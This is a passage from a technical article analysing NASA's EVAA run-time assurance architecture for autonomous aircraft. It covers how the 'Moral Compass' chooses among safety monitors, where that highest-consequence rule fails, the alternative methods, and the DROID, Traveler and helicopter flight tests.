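The teenager analogy is a good argument for requiring evidence before granting freedom, but it is misleading about what the aircraft learns. A teenager who understands why speeding is dangerous can apply that understanding to an icy road that no parent ever mentioned. EVAA's monitors apply values that people have programmed, so a situation the rule-writers overlooked may receive the wrong value every time. Norris and Warwick's *NASA Tests ‘Moral Compass’ For Autonomous Aircraft* refers to "an internalized set of values", but the values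 remain a replaceable part of the software. Skoog's 2016 slides quote a dictionary definition of autonomy that includes "moral independence", which EVAA deliberately does not give the aircraft.

### When moral standards differ

A reader commenting on the Aviation Week podcast objected that moral compasses vary with geography, and asked about one defined by Nazis or al-Qaeda. Skoog had partly anticipated this objection in the interview, acknowledging that people may not all have the same morals and emphasizing that the architecture "does not dictate what that weighting should be".

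An experiment called the Moral Machine provides evidence that the differences are real. *Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering* (2026), a preprint about drones that keep birds away from runways, describes how participants chose who would die in 13 unavoidable accidents involving a self-driving vehicle. When the researchers sorted the answers by location, the participants fell into three broad groups. A single worldwide table of consequences would therefore impose some people's priorities on others.

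Skoog's reply answers this part of the objection, because two countries can use the same verified software with different rules, and neither has to accept NASA's ranking. Explicit weights are also easier to examine than a pilot's habits or the internal values of a neural network. A city council could read a table that ranked a privacy violation as less serious than a broken drone and demand a change.

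The reply does not help with the reader's more extreme examples. A framework that accepts any weights will accept a table that ranks the mission above the lives of people on the ground. Cryptographic signatures could prevent an operator from loading unapproved rules, but someone would still have to decide who may approve them. EVAA moves that decision from programmers to whoever controls the rules, and it cannot ensure that those people use their power well.

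The framework is also less neutral than the reply suggests, because the comparison involves moral choices. It places every harm on one scale and counts only the largest. Five violations with a consequence of 10 each never outrank a single violation with a consequence of 11, unless the rules combine them. A community that cared about total damage would need a different selection rule as well as different weights.

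Some moral views don't fit easily on a scale of consequences. *Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering* contrasts consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, with deontological ethics, which judges them by duties and prohibitions. Decision theorists often represent a prohibition as a hard constraint. For example, a community might forbid an aircraft from ever steering toward an uninvolved person, even to save several others. The Rules of Behavior could approximate this prohibition by assigning a very high consequence to violating it, but if another monitor reported an equally high consequence, the two would tie and the prohibition would not automatically prevail.

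The preprint lists designing scoring functions and resolving moral tensions as unsolved problems, and argues that assurance should examine both the optimization and the moral judgment behind it. For EVAA, that would mean reviewing the selection rule and the choice of monitors as well as the table of weights. A weight has no effect unless a monitor checks for the harm it describes. If hikers are standing on the slope in the valley and no monitor detects people, the worst consequence of the right turn is still 10.

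## Where can the highest-consequence rule go wrong?

The highest-consequence rule guarantees only that the monitor reporting the worst harm gets control. That monitor's maneuver may still be unsafe for the other hazards, and the harm it reports may not be real. Hobbs and colleagues describe two of the weaknesses, the risk of crossing a second boundary and the burden of verifying the switch. The others are inferences from the rule as Skoog described it, and the numbers in the examples are illustrative.

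### Two monitors that are each safe alone

Suppose a drone is flying at 45 knots into a narrowing gap between a slope too steep to climb on its left and the edge of closed airspace on its right. Each boundary lies at 30 degrees to the drone's course, so the two meet straight ahead.

At 45 degrees of bank, the drone turns with a radius of about 180 feet. To avoid the slope, it must turn right 30 degrees, which takes 180 × (1 − cos 30°), or 24 feet, of room. The terrain monitor therefore waits until the slope is 24 feet away. The airspace monitor does the same calculation for a left turn and also waits. Both act when the drone is 48 feet from the point where the boundaries meet, and each requests a turn across the other's boundary.

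By then no maneuver avoids both hazards, so the Moral Compass can only select which boundary the drone crosses. The drone's last chance to turn back came eight seconds earlier, about 670 feet before the meeting point. Neither monitor was wrong, because each maneuver would have worked if its hazard had been the only one.

The mathematics of run-time assurance explains why. Hobbs and colleagues define the viability kernel of a constraint set *C* as the largest set of states from which some series of commands can keep the aircraft inside *C* forever. It follows from this definition that, for two hazards,

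Viab(*C*₁ ∩ *C*₂) ⊆ Viab(*C*₁) ∩ Viab(*C*₂)

The right side contains the states from which the aircraft can avoid each hazard separately. The left side contains those from which it can avoid both, and it may be much smaller. At 300 feet from the meeting point, the drone can avoid either hazard alone but not both. Separate proofs that each monitor works show only that the aircraft can avoid each hazard separately.

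Larger margins would help, but in this gap each monitor would have to act 14 times farther from the meeting point. Using that margin everywhere would interrupt many flights past a single slope or boundary, where the drone had plenty of room.

### When control keeps changing hands

A conflict can also last longer than one maneuver. Suppose a drone is flying below an airspace ceiling of 400 feet above sea level, and the ground rises until the terrain monitor requires at least 405 feet. The terrain monitor has the higher consequence, so it takes control and commands a climb. At 405 feet its warning ends, and the airspace monitor takes control and commands a descent. The terrain monitor then takes over again. If the software checks ten times a second and each monitor releases control as soon as its warning ends, control could change hands up to ten times a second.

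Engineers call this rapid alternation chatter. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment and make the ride unpleasant for passengers. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considered only recoveries that never return control to the mission software and left those that do for future work.

One remedy is hysteresis, or using different limits to start and end a recovery. If the terrain monitor takes over below 405 feet but keeps control until 425, a drone that climbs and descends at 500 feet per minute needs about 2.4 seconds to cross the band. Control then switches about 25 times a minute instead of 600. However, the drone rises 25 feet above the ceiling instead of 5, and control keeps alternating because the terrain limit and the ceiling still conflict.

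A minimum hold time has a similar drawback. If each monitor keeps control for at least five seconds, the drone climbs about 42 feet during each hold. The designers must also decide whether another monitor can break the hold. If none can, an airplane closing at 155 knots covers about 1,300 feet before the traffic monitor can respond. Letting only monitors with higher consequences break the hold solves that problem, but it allows the terrain monitor to keep interrupting the airspace monitor.

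The persistence checks described earlier would miss this pattern if they measured only how long one monitor stays in control, since no monitor keeps control for more than a few seconds at a time. A check that counted changes of control could detect it. With a limit of ten changes a minute, the check would trip after about 24 seconds, though it might also trip during a legitimate flight around several obstacles. The drone would then need somewhere else to go. A re-planner could turn it back toward lower ground, which would remove the conflict instead of slowing the alternation.

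### A certain loss against a small chance of a death

A rule that compares only severity can give up a great deal to prevent an unlikely accident. Suppose an empty drone cannot satisfy both its terrain monitor and its traffic monitor. Ignoring the terrain monitor means certain loss of the drone, while ignoring the traffic monitor means a 5 percent chance of killing someone. With the earlier weights of 10 for losing the drone and 100 for a death, the rule follows the traffic monitor and loses the drone. A rule that compared expected harm would follow the terrain monitor, because ignoring it has an expected harm of 10, compared with 5 for ignoring the traffic monitor.

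Over 100 such encounters, following the severity rule would destroy 100 drones and prevent about five deaths. Many people would accept losing 20 drones to save a life, so the severity rule may give the better answer here. The expected-harm calculation favored the opposite choice because its weights, 100 for a death and 10 for a lost drone, make a death only ten times as bad as a lost drone.

If the probability of a death is *p*, saving the drone minimizes expected harm unless a death counts for more than 1/*p* drones. This break-even rises as the probability falls, from 20 drones at 5 percent to 10,000 at one in 10,000. A severity rule has no such break-even. Its only limit is the probability at which a monitor starts to request control, so a small change to that threshold can change how much a life counts for in the system's decisions.

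The rule does worse when ignoring either monitor puts people at risk. Suppose ignoring the terrain monitor means certain death for one passenger, with a weight of 100, and ignoring the traffic monitor means a 1 percent chance of a collision that would kill three people, with a weight of 300. Under the rule, which compares only severity, the aircraft follows the traffic monitor and the passenger dies. The expected harm is 100 for ignoring the terrain monitor and 3 for ignoring the traffic monitor, so comparing expected harm instead would save the passenger.

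Expected harm also has a weakness, because the software must estimate probabilities in seconds from uncertain data. In the first example, the choice reverses if the true chance of a death is above 10 percent, so an estimate slightly under half the true value leads to the wrong choice. A severity rule still needs a probability threshold, but estimation errors matter only near it. A compromise would give the monitors a few broad probability bands, such as "likely" and "remote". Engineers could test every combination of band and severity, and a remote collision would no longer automatically outrank a certain crash.

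### More monitors bring more interruptions and more tests

Each monitor has its own false alarms, and their rates add:

λ_total = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₈

If eight monitors each cause one nuisance activation per 100 flight hours, the aircraft has eight per 100 hours, or one every 12.5 hours. The chance of at least one on a two-hour flight rises from 2 percent with a single monitor to about 15 percent with eight. For the total to return to one per 100 hours, each monitor would have to average one per 800 hours. Adding the rates overstates the number of interruptions if several monitors often give false alarms at the same time.

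Pilots may not tolerate even the lower rate. Hobbs and colleagues report that during a study of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The developers had set its timing with a 1995 experiment, in which pilots dove toward the ground and triggered the recovery when they felt they had to. Based on the results, a recovery counted as nuisance-free if it began less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late. Each EVAA monitor would need its own criterion, and an equivalent test for privacy is hard to imagine.

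Ranking by consequence also makes some false alarms worse than others. If the traffic radar reports an airplane that is not there, the traffic monitor's false request outranks a genuine request from the terrain monitor. The monitor for the most serious hazard needs to be the most reliable, because no lower-ranked monitor can correct its errors.

Separate monitors reduce the testing of each monitor, but the number of combinations still grows quickly. Eight monitors have 28 pairs. The number of ways that two or more can request control together is

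2⁸ − 8 − 1 = 247

where the subtraction removes the eight single requests and the case with no request at all. Sorting each hazard into ten situations, as in the earlier example, gives 80 tests for the monitors alone. Testing every pair adds 28 × 10 × 10, or 2,800 cases, and every group of three adds another 56,000. A ninth monitor would add eight pairs and 255 combinations in total.

Engineers planning tests treat combinations of protections as separate work. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a hypothetical flight test named Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with another. The test's objectives included testing collision avoidance, testing the geofence and then testing both together, which is the only combination two protections allow.

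Most of the 247 combinations may be too unlikely to matter, or may lead to the same result as a simpler case. The comparison inside the Moral Compass is also easy to check, since it only finds the largest number in a short list. Predicting where the aircraft will end up after the selected maneuver is hard, because that depends on terrain, traffic and aircraft performance as well as on the code.

### One wrong position can mislead several monitors

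The calculations so far assume that the monitors fail independently, but several of them use the same navigation data. The Have Leash analysis lists GPS loss as a possible cause of three hazards: flying too close to another aircraft or terrain, leaving the permitted airspace, and failing to carry out the planned operation.

A wrong position can be more dangerous than a missing one. Suppose a drone is flying north along its route, with a hill 400 feet to its left and a geofence 450 feet to its right. A navigation error then shifts its estimated position 500 feet to the right of its true position. The airspace monitor calculates that the drone has crossed the fence and turns it left. Once the monitor releases control, the mission software keeps flying the drone left to return to the route. The terrain monitor uses the same wrong position, so it still calculates 500 feet of clearance when the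 drone reaches the hill.

The same error caused a false alarm in one monitor and a missed alarm in another. The Moral Compass detected no conflict because the terrain monitor made no request. The airspace monitor and the mission software indicated the same direction, but this was not independent confirmation because both used the same wrong position. The shared collision-avoidance code described earlier creates a similar risk.

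Auto GCAS does nothing when its data are doubtful. That is reasonable when a pilot aboard can still see the terrain. In an aircraft without a pilot, doing nothing because the position data are bad could remove protection from terrain, obstacles and airspace violations all at once. EVAA therefore needs an independent source of position at least as much as it needs a good way to choose among monitors.

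### How the alternatives compare

The simplest alternative is a fixed priority, such as traffic first, terrain second and airspace third. It works the same way as EVAA's rule if each monitor always reports the same consequence. Fixed priority is easier to inspect, but it cannot account for circumstances, such as whether anyone is aboard or whether a geofence protects a meadow or a runway.

Another method lets every monitor rule out maneuvers before the system chooses one. In the narrowing gap, the terrain monitor could rule out the left turn and the airspace monitor the right turn. If they checked far enough ahead, the drone would turn back while it still had room. NASA may have planned a version of this, judging by the label in Skoog's diagram.

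If every monitor has a veto, the aircraft may be left with no maneuver to fly. Suppose it has nine maneuvers, the number in Auto ACAS, and in a crowded situation each of eight monitors independently rejects each maneuver with probability 0.2. A given maneuver then passes all eight monitors with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, and the chance that none of the nine passes is about 19 percent. A faulty monitor that rejected every maneuver would always leave the aircraft with none. The system therefore still needs a ranking for when it must overrule a monitor.

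An integrated algorithm such as Auto ICAS considers the hazards together from the start. AFRL cites a Defense Department projection that Auto ICAS would save 18 aircraft, eight pilots and $2.2 billion by 2040 on two types of fighter. The projection depends on a system that still needed more development and flight testing and that covers two hazards, compared with eight in EVAA's fullest diagram. Work on combining protections continues, including in Shield AI's 2025 flights.

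The most mathematical alternative uses control barrier functions. Each hazard gets a function *h* that is positive while the aircraft is safe and falls to zero at the edge of the safe set. Near the edge, the software limits how fast *h* may fall. It then finds the command closest to the one the mission software wanted that respects every limit:

minimize ‖*u* − *u*_des‖² subject to d*h*_i/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*_i) for every hazard *i*

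Here *u* is the command, *u*_des is the mission software's command, and α sets how gently the system intervenes. For a hovering drone whose speed the software controls directly, let *h* be the distance to a wall and let α(*h*) be 0.2*h*. The drone may then approach the wall at up to 20 feet per second when it is 100 feet away and 10 feet per second when it is 50 feet away. Because the limit tightens gradually, the command changes smoothly and chatter largely disappears.

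This method can also fail because no command satisfies every limit. Suppose the wall is 60 feet to the drone's right, and another aircraft 50 feet to its left is approaching at 30 feet per second. The limit for traffic requires the drone to move right at 20 feet per second or more, while the limit for the wall allows no more than 12. A drone that can fly at 40 feet per second could satisfy either limit but not both. Hobbs and colleagues give a mathematical condition for whether a command exists, but it checks each limit separately, so this example passes despite the conflict.

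Published designs address the gap by adding a backup. In *A ROS Package for UAV Run Time Assurance with In-the-Loop Reachability*, Llanes and Coogan describe their quadrotor software, which switches to a prepared maneuver when the optimization has no solution. In this maneuver, the drone slows down and returns to where it was. The drone avoided two obstacles on a circular path in simulation, and the hardware demonstration used one obstacle. The backup suits aircraft that can hover and obstacles that don't move. An airplane cannot stop in flight, and the place a drone returns to may no longer be safe if other aircraft are nearby.

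Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, tested several constraints at once on a group of simulated spacecraft. In randomized trials, one central system always kept the group safe, but decentralized control sometimes failed. This is encouraging for joint optimization, though random trials can miss rare failures. The comparison with EVAA is also loose, since the study divided control among spacecraft and EVAA divides it among hazards on one aircraft.

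A last approach is to blend the recommendations. In 2008, Tech Briefs described a robot control system from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that combines the proposals of all its behaviors into a consensus that is "good enough" for conflicting goals. Blending works well for goals that allow a compromise, such as saving power while making progress. It is much less suitable for opposite emergency turns, because the average of the two may not avoid either hazard.

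| Method | If one maneuver avoids every hazard | If none does | Adding a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest consequence | May miss it | Guards against the worst reported harm | New monitor and consequence values; test the combinations |
| Fixed priority | May miss it | Guards against the top-ranked hazard | New monitor and rank; test the combinations |
| Shared vetoes | Finds it if it is on the list | Needs a second rule | New monitor must judge every maneuver |
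| Integrated algorithm | Finds it if the search includes it | Depends on the built-in ranking | Rework and retest the algorithm |
| Barrier functions | Can find it if the limits are compatible | Needs a backup maneuver | New limit; check it against all the others |
| Blended consensus | May dilute it | Compromises, perhaps unsafely | New behavior; retune the weights |

### Why the designers kept the rule simple

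NASA's designers had good reasons to accept a rule that can miss the best maneuver. Skoog told Aviation Week that his group began with people who had brought digital computing to high-performance aircraft in the early 1980s and had seen how hard complex software was to verify. They therefore kept the code small and insisted that people be able to predict what the system would do. An aircraft that occasionally chooses the second-best escape for a known reason may be easier to trust than one that chooses better but can't be fully checked.

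Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) support this reasoning in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*. They warn that the logic that chooses among several monitors and backups may have to do so under uncertainty. It could then become at least as hard to assure as the complex function it guards, which would defeat the purpose of run-time assurance. They are more optimistic if engineers can specify that logic precisely. EVAA's comparison meets that condition, as long as the Rules of Behavior stay simple too. Adding probability estimates and local exceptions to the rules would move the complexity there from the switch.

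The rule is also fast and always produces an answer, as long as the programmers have decided how to break ties. Choosing among the mission software and eight monitors takes eight comparisons, whereas an optimization may have no solution when the aircraft needs one. In early slides, Skoog asks for "quick and decisive mitigation" of hazards. Hobbs and colleagues add that small or older aircraft may lack the computing power for an optimal method, and that people trust a maneuver more when they understand it and it matches their training.

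Determinism also helps investigators after an accident. The Moral Compass makes the same choice given the same recorded inputs, so they can reproduce the decision and correct the value that caused it. A reproducible decision can still be unsafe, because the drone in the narrowing gap would cross a boundary every time.

How much this matters depends on how often hazards coincide. If each of eight monitors took control for ten seconds once per 100 flight hours, independently and at random, two of them would overlap about once in 64,000 flight hours, and some of those pairs would call for the same maneuver. At that rate, a complicated method could easily introduce more errors than it prevented. But real hazards cluster. For example, a drone flying low near an airport in hilly country meets terrain, traffic and restricted airspace together. For such flights, letting the monitors veto maneuvers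 before the Moral Compass compares consequences would probably be worth the extra tests, and the existing rule could still apply when every maneuver is vetoed.

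## What have flight and simulator tests shown?

NASA has shown in flight that its ground monitor can steer slow aircraft away from terrain. It has published much less about how EVAA chooses between monitors, and it describes only one flight, in 2017, in which two of them conflicted. The ground monitor's software flew on a model airplane by 2012, and the first version of EVAA flew in 2017. NASA tested the second version in simulators after the pandemic interrupted plans for flight tests. In 2022 and 2023, EVAA's software flew on two helicopters, mainly to carry out maneuvers that other programs had chosen. Those flights also exposed faults that had gone undetected in simulators.

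### A model airplane with a smartphone aboard

In 2011 the team behind the F-16 tests began converting a hobby radio-controlled airplane into a research aircraft. NASA named it the Dryden Remotely Operated Integrated Drone (DROID), after its Dryden center, which it renamed Armstrong in 2014. According to sUAS News' *Are These the DROIDs You’re Looking For?* (2011), DROID was the center's newest and smallest research aircraft, and NASA planned to use it to develop a collision-avoidance app for smartphones. A photograph in NASA's *DROID* shows it in front of the F-16D that flew the software in 2010.

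One of Skoog's slides shows an avoidance event from NASA's small-drone tests, presumably DROID's. It is labeled flight 18, event 6, at 45 knots with a 100-foot buffer, which suggests the team made at least 18 flights. If the drone was heading straight for a slope at that speed, a response 1.3 seconds late would have used up the buffer.

By the final flights in May 2012, the software ran on an Android phone aboard the aircraft and sent its commands to the autopilot. Unmanned Systems Technology's *NASA Successfully Test Auto GCAS on Small UAVs* (2012) reports that the software consistently commanded a pull-up or sharp turn when the aircraft came too close to mountainous terrain. The photograph in NASA's *DROID* (2012) shows the aircraft in a hard, climbing right turn away from a rocky ridge. A phone could therefore run the terrain calculation fast enough for a small aircraft.

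The team also compared a version with one escape path to a version with several. According to Unmanned Systems Technology, the version with several caused fewer nuisance activations, as expected if the system waits for the last usable escape. DROID had no pilot aboard, so a nuisance activation presumably meant interrupting a flight that still had room to continue.

Putting the phone aboard removed the earlier flights' need for a constant radio link to the ground station. Skoog, then the project manager, told The Air Cache (2012) that the system started its recoveries close to the last possible moment despite "numerous losses of communications", some of them just as the aircraft had to avoid the mountain. Mountains block radio signals, so a link is most likely to fail near the slope that the aircraft has to avoid. During a dropout, software on the ground can't turn the aircraft, even if it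 has data on the hill. At 45 knots, the aircraft would travel 228 feet in a three-second dropout, more than twice the buffer on Skoog's slide.

In its last two flights, DROID made five automatic fly-ups and ridge crossings over mountains near Edwards, California. Five successes alone are weak evidence of reliability. If a system fails independently with probability *p* in each test, the chance of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest failure rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5 percent of the time is

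*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For five tests, this is 45 percent. For the 1,670 automatic pull-ups in the F-16D tests, it is less than 0.2 percent.

The calculation understates the evidence for DROID in two ways. It counts only five recoveries, which came at the end of a longer series. It also ignores how closely the aircraft followed its predicted path. Missing the hill could be luck, but staying within a few feet of the predicted path supports the aircraft model used for all the other predictions.

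*Small UAV Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design Considerations* (Sorokowski, Skoog and colleagues, 2015) gives the technical account of the tests. Three of its four authors worked for the Air Force's 412th Test Wing, so people outside NASA helped report the results. NASA's *Improved Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes the mobile-device tests, including those in a real Cirrus SR22, as meant to prove that an app was feasible, which takes much less evidence than proving that pilots could rely on one.

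### The 2017 flights and the two competing monitors

DROID tested a single monitor, so no other monitor could compete with it for control. The Traveler project then flew EVAA with both a ground monitor and an airspace monitor.

According to Skoog's slides, EVAA began to fly in May 2017, only about six months after the team completed the requirements in November 2016. The team finished the design in February and the code in March. In March it also finished testing with the flight hardware connected to a simulator, and completed flights that measured how the aircraft itself behaved. The combined checks ended in May.

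Skoog's earlier slides on NASA's planned tests list two aircraft, the QR4 and the Elissa, and four kinds of range: indoor, urban, rural desert and high-altitude wilderness. The slides about the 2017 flights do not name the aircraft or the range for the flight with competing monitors.

Skoog's map of that flight, with its no-fly zone and 600-foot obstacle, has the title "EVAA Command Delegation with Conflicting Multi-Monitor Resolution".

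In the most likely sequence, the waypoint follower flew a route that led toward the no-fly zone, and the airspace monitor took control and turned the aircraft away before it crossed the boundary. That turn brought the aircraft toward the obstacle, so the ground monitor took over and steered around or above it. Once neither monitor predicted a violation, the waypoint follower resumed the route. The map is also consistent with the ground monitor acting first and its maneuver leading toward the no-fly zone.

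Whether the monitors acted in turn or at the same time matters more than their order. If the airspace monitor released control before the ground monitor made a request, the Moral Compass had only one request to consider at a time, and a much simpler switch could have flown the same path. If the ground monitor made its request while the airspace monitor was still turning the aircraft, the Moral Compass had to compare two consequences. The word "conflicting" in the title suggests that the requests overlapped. A log of both consequence values during the overlap would confirm this, but the slides do not include one.

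They also omit the number of flights, any failures and how close the aircraft came to either hazard. Without the distances, it is hard to tell an aircraft that passed 200 feet outside the no-fly zone from one that crossed its edge for one second, because both would leave similar lines on a small map. Crossing the edge could still count as correct behavior if the rules ranked avoiding the obstacle above staying out of the zone.

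Skoog (2017) presented *Trustworthy Autonomy Development and Flight Demonstration Multi-Monitor Run Time Assurance Research Update* to visitors from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations aviation agency, on June 29, less than two months after the first flights. The version of the slides with the map is newer, because it mentions an industry standard published in October 2017. The mapped flight could therefore come from any point in the campaign.

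#### Was the obstacle real?

It is unclear from the slides whether the 600-foot obstacle was a physical structure or existed only in EVAA's database. Skoog's plan for the test ranges included "instrumented obstacles", which sounds like physical objects with sensors on them. On a photograph page in later slides, Skoog also mentions laser-scan data for avoiding obstacles, which could describe the surroundings of a real tower. But the obstacle may have been virtual, since a real one would be as tall as a skyscraper of more than 40 floors, and NASA used an imaginary wall for a similar test in 2023.

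A virtual obstacle is a reasonable choice for early flights because the aircraft won't hit anything if the recovery fails. It tests whether the monitor acts in time, whether the coupler sends the right commands and whether the aircraft can fly the maneuver, but not whether the map puts the obstacle in the right place. If the map placed a real tower 80 feet from its true position, a drone could fly the software's maneuver perfectly and still hit the tower. Traveler's plan for its first demonstration specified that obstacle positions would come from stored data. Under that plan, neither a virtual nor a real obstacle would have tested active sensing.

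### Resilient Autonomy moves into simulators

The first version had shown that two monitors could work together on one aircraft. Resilient Autonomy was meant to add traffic avoidance, forced landing and the other functions an aircraft would need to fly without a pilot or a radio link.

NASA chose L3Harris's HQ-90 drone for this. In Skoog's slides, it has a wingspan of 14 feet 8 inches, a maximum takeoff weight of 103 pounds and a payload of 20 to 30 pounds. In NASA's later article, it weighs 120 pounds and has a payload of 8 to 22 pounds. The smaller payload would have left less room for EVAA's radar, cameras and computer, and a heavier payload shortens the drone's flight time.

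Under the test plan, a commercial autopilot called Piccolo 2 would have flown the drone, with a safety pilot as backup on a separate radio connection. Other aircraft would have served as targets, including some that did not broadcast their positions.

The team divided the software into four builds, so that each step tested one new part of the system.

| Build | What EVAA could do | What NASA reported |
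|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the sensors without controlling the aircraft | Work began with this build |
| 2 | Fly an avoidance maneuver when a person threw a switch | Maneuvers flown in the simulator from early May 2020 |
| 3 | Decide for itself when to avoid the ground and other aircraft | Simulator results for traffic, without figures |
| 4 | Also handle forced landings, well-clear separation, airspace boundaries, new routes and health checks | Results for forced landing, without figures |

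The second build is the most useful for finding the cause of an error. A person triggers the maneuver instead of the monitor, so if the aircraft climbs too slowly, the fault must lie in the coupler, the autopilot, the aircraft or the model of its performance. Engineers can then correct the predictions before EVAA starts triggering the maneuver automatically.

NASA was preparing to fly this build when California ordered people to stay at home in 2020. It kept its plan for flights for some time, and photographed staff fitting the HQ-90's wings that October. NASA says the team did not complete the flight tests. The team may have made a few early flights, but NASA's article describes none, and all the flight results in it come from simulators. Navigation flights in 2021 with another drone, the Alta 8, did not test EVAA's monitors.

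Working from home, NASA staff showed the X-Plane demonstration to the Defense Department and the FAA over Microsoft Teams, with the software lead as the pilot. According to Skoog, the person at the controls also had to do the support work that a flight test normally spreads among several people on the ground. The demonstration was a good test of whether the real hardware could run the algorithms, but it revealed little about how a pilot responds to a takeover, because the pilot had written the software and had other jobs to do at the same time.

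NASA's simulation of a Cirrus SR22 in the Sierra Nevada reproduced the conditions that bush pilots face. Separate, earlier flights of the phone app in a real SR22 showed that the terrain software can run in that type of airplane. NASA does not describe a flight in which EVAA automatically pulled a real SR22 away from a mountain.

### How good were the traffic and landing results?

NASA's strongest claim from the simulators is that, in tests and analysis, EVAA avoided midair collisions at a rate "greatly exceeding" standards under consideration for small unmanned aircraft. The article does not name the standards or give EVAA's rate, and standards under consideration can change before anyone adopts them.

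Engineers often score traffic avoidance with a risk ratio:

risk ratio = near misses with the system ÷ near misses without it

Both counts come from the same set of encounters, so a lower ratio means fewer near misses with the system. Suppose that 10,000 simulated encounters would produce 1,000 near misses if neither aircraft maneuvered. The system prevents 920 of them but turns 20 harmless encounters into near misses. The total is then 100 near misses, and the ratio is 0.10. Subtracting only the prevented cases would give 0.08, which leaves out the 20 near misses caused by the system's own maneuvers.

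The ratio depends heavily on how the simulator models sensors. If the sensors in the example miss 15 percent of the other aircraft, the system never responds to 150 of the 1,000 dangerous encounters. It fails to resolve 8 percent of the remaining 850, which is 68, and creates 17 new near misses instead of 20. The total rises to 235, and the ratio more than doubles to about 0.24. The same avoidance algorithm could pass or fail the same standard depending on how well the radar is assumed to perform.

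The X-Plane demonstration used simulated sensor signals, and the article on the traffic result does not describe how the team modeled missing or late data or selected the encounters. The result is encouraging for the algorithm, because poor logic would fail even with perfect information, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the algorithm would protect a drone with a small radar.

NASA compared the forced-landing result for rural and wilderness areas with "human pilot line of sight safety capabilities", which could mean those of a pilot looking for a field from the cockpit or a remote pilot watching the drone from the ground. A pilot at 1,500 feet can compare fields for miles around, but a person half a mile from a drone may be unable to see what is directly underneath it, so a computer with a good map could easily beat that person. NASA does not give the number of pilots or landing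 sites, or explain how it scored them.

NASA evaluated the system in several ways, many of which it says involved field inspections. If people visited the sites the software had chosen, they could find a fence, a ditch or a new building missing from the map. Such visits would test the choice of site better than a simulator could, but they would not show whether an aircraft without power could reach the site in a gusty wind.

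NASA also reports no result for towns and suburbs, where the ranking of harms matters most. A drone over a suburb may have to choose between a road, a school field and a row of gardens, while wilderness usually has several places where a small drone could come down without hurting anyone.

### EVAA flies on two helicopters

EVAA flew again as the "middleware" in two Sikorsky helicopters, the S-76 and the Black Hawk, which stood in for the air taxis that NASA expects to need automatic traffic avoidance. *Integration of Automated Systems Test Campaign NC-IAS* (Baccheschi, Eng and colleagues, 2024) describes 23 missions totaling 71.7 flight hours between August 2022 and October 2023.

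Only one avoidance program was active at a time, which NASA describes as a step toward future research. The Moral Compass never had to choose between competing programs, so the campaign adds no evidence about the highest-consequence rule, even though it has by far the most flight hours of any with EVAA. Baccheschi and colleagues list several monitors "all operating simultaneously" as future work.

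EVAA's main job was to make the helicopters meet at the right place. Two helicopters each flying at 100 knots on crossing paths close at about 240 feet per second, so a timing error of 2.5 seconds shifts their separation by about a tenth of a nautical mile. In some encounters, that was the whole planned separation. EVAA flew both aircraft along planned paths, and when everything was ready, one of two other programs took over the avoidance. ACAS Xr looks for an imminent conflict, and NASA's Autonomous Operations Planner searches for a better route several minutes ahead.

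The team measured how well the S-76 followed EVAA's commands. In steady winds of 25 knots with gusts of about 40, it usually stayed within 50 feet of its path laterally and 30 feet vertically, and it started maneuvers within a second of the planned time. This is the most precise published evidence that EVAA's coupler can make a real aircraft follow a predicted path, which every monitor requires.

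The traffic maneuvers were gentle, however. The teams agreed on turns of 3 degrees per second, which take only about 15 degrees of bank at 100 knots, and climbs or descents of 500 feet per minute. Accuracy in these turns does not establish the same accuracy in a 45-degree emergency turn.

The final series, in October 2023, completed all 33 planned encounters with ACAS Xr and 34 of 51 with the planner, with some of the rest left out because time ran short. The crews broke off two encounters, one because the Black Hawk's transponder had the wrong settings and the other after the S-76 had begun its automatic escape. In the second, ACAS Xr was using a setting for dense traffic, which protects 1,500 feet to each side instead of 4,000. Baccheschi and colleagues judged that the escape would have prevented a collision but might not have kept the distance that the test rules required, and they left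 the case for the ACAS Xr team to review. The case may show a failure in ACAS Xr, which EVAA hosted, but it is little evidence about EVAA itself.

#### Two tests of ground avoidance

NASA's ground monitor controlled the S-76 in two tests. In the first, on October 18, the helicopter descended toward Long Island Sound at 90 knots on a path 7 degrees below the horizon, losing about 1,100 feet per minute. In the second, five days later, it flew toward a virtual wall 3,000 feet tall.

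The first test was an easy case because water is flat, its height is well known and the approach was shallow. If the monitor had acted a second late, the helicopter would have lost another 18 feet of altitude, compared with 477 feet in the F-16 dive discussed earlier. The wall was harder for the maneuver, since a helicopter may need to turn away from something that tall, but it had the same limits as any virtual obstacle. By the formula used for DROID, two successful tests cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 77 percent. NASA presented the tests as demonstrations, and they are useful because they show that the monitor works with a helicopter's controls, which the F-16 and DROID tests could not show.

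#### EVAA as the untrusted function

During these flights, Sikorsky's MATRIX flight software and a safety pilot provided safeguards outside EVAA. Sikorsky had designed MATRIX to level A, while NASA developed its research software to level D. If NASA's software commanded something beyond MATRIX's limits, the helicopter would return to its trusted flight controls. The safety pilot, in the left seat, could also disconnect NASA's software with a button.

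The arrangement reverses the roles in EVAA's own design, because on the helicopters EVAA was the unverified program. Baccheschi and colleagues say this protection let NASA change its software quickly and shortened the schedule. Their experience is good evidence for the central idea of run-time assurance, but not for EVAA's ability to serve as the trusted part, because EVAA did not have to be trustworthy while Sikorsky's software and a human pilot protected it.

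### Faults that appeared only in flight

The helicopter campaign also tested how far simulations can replace flights. With a few exceptions, the encounters in flight matched what the teams had seen in simulation. Both used the same automatic routes, which made the comparison fair. But some of the exceptions would have been serious for a monitor that had to protect an aircraft by itself.

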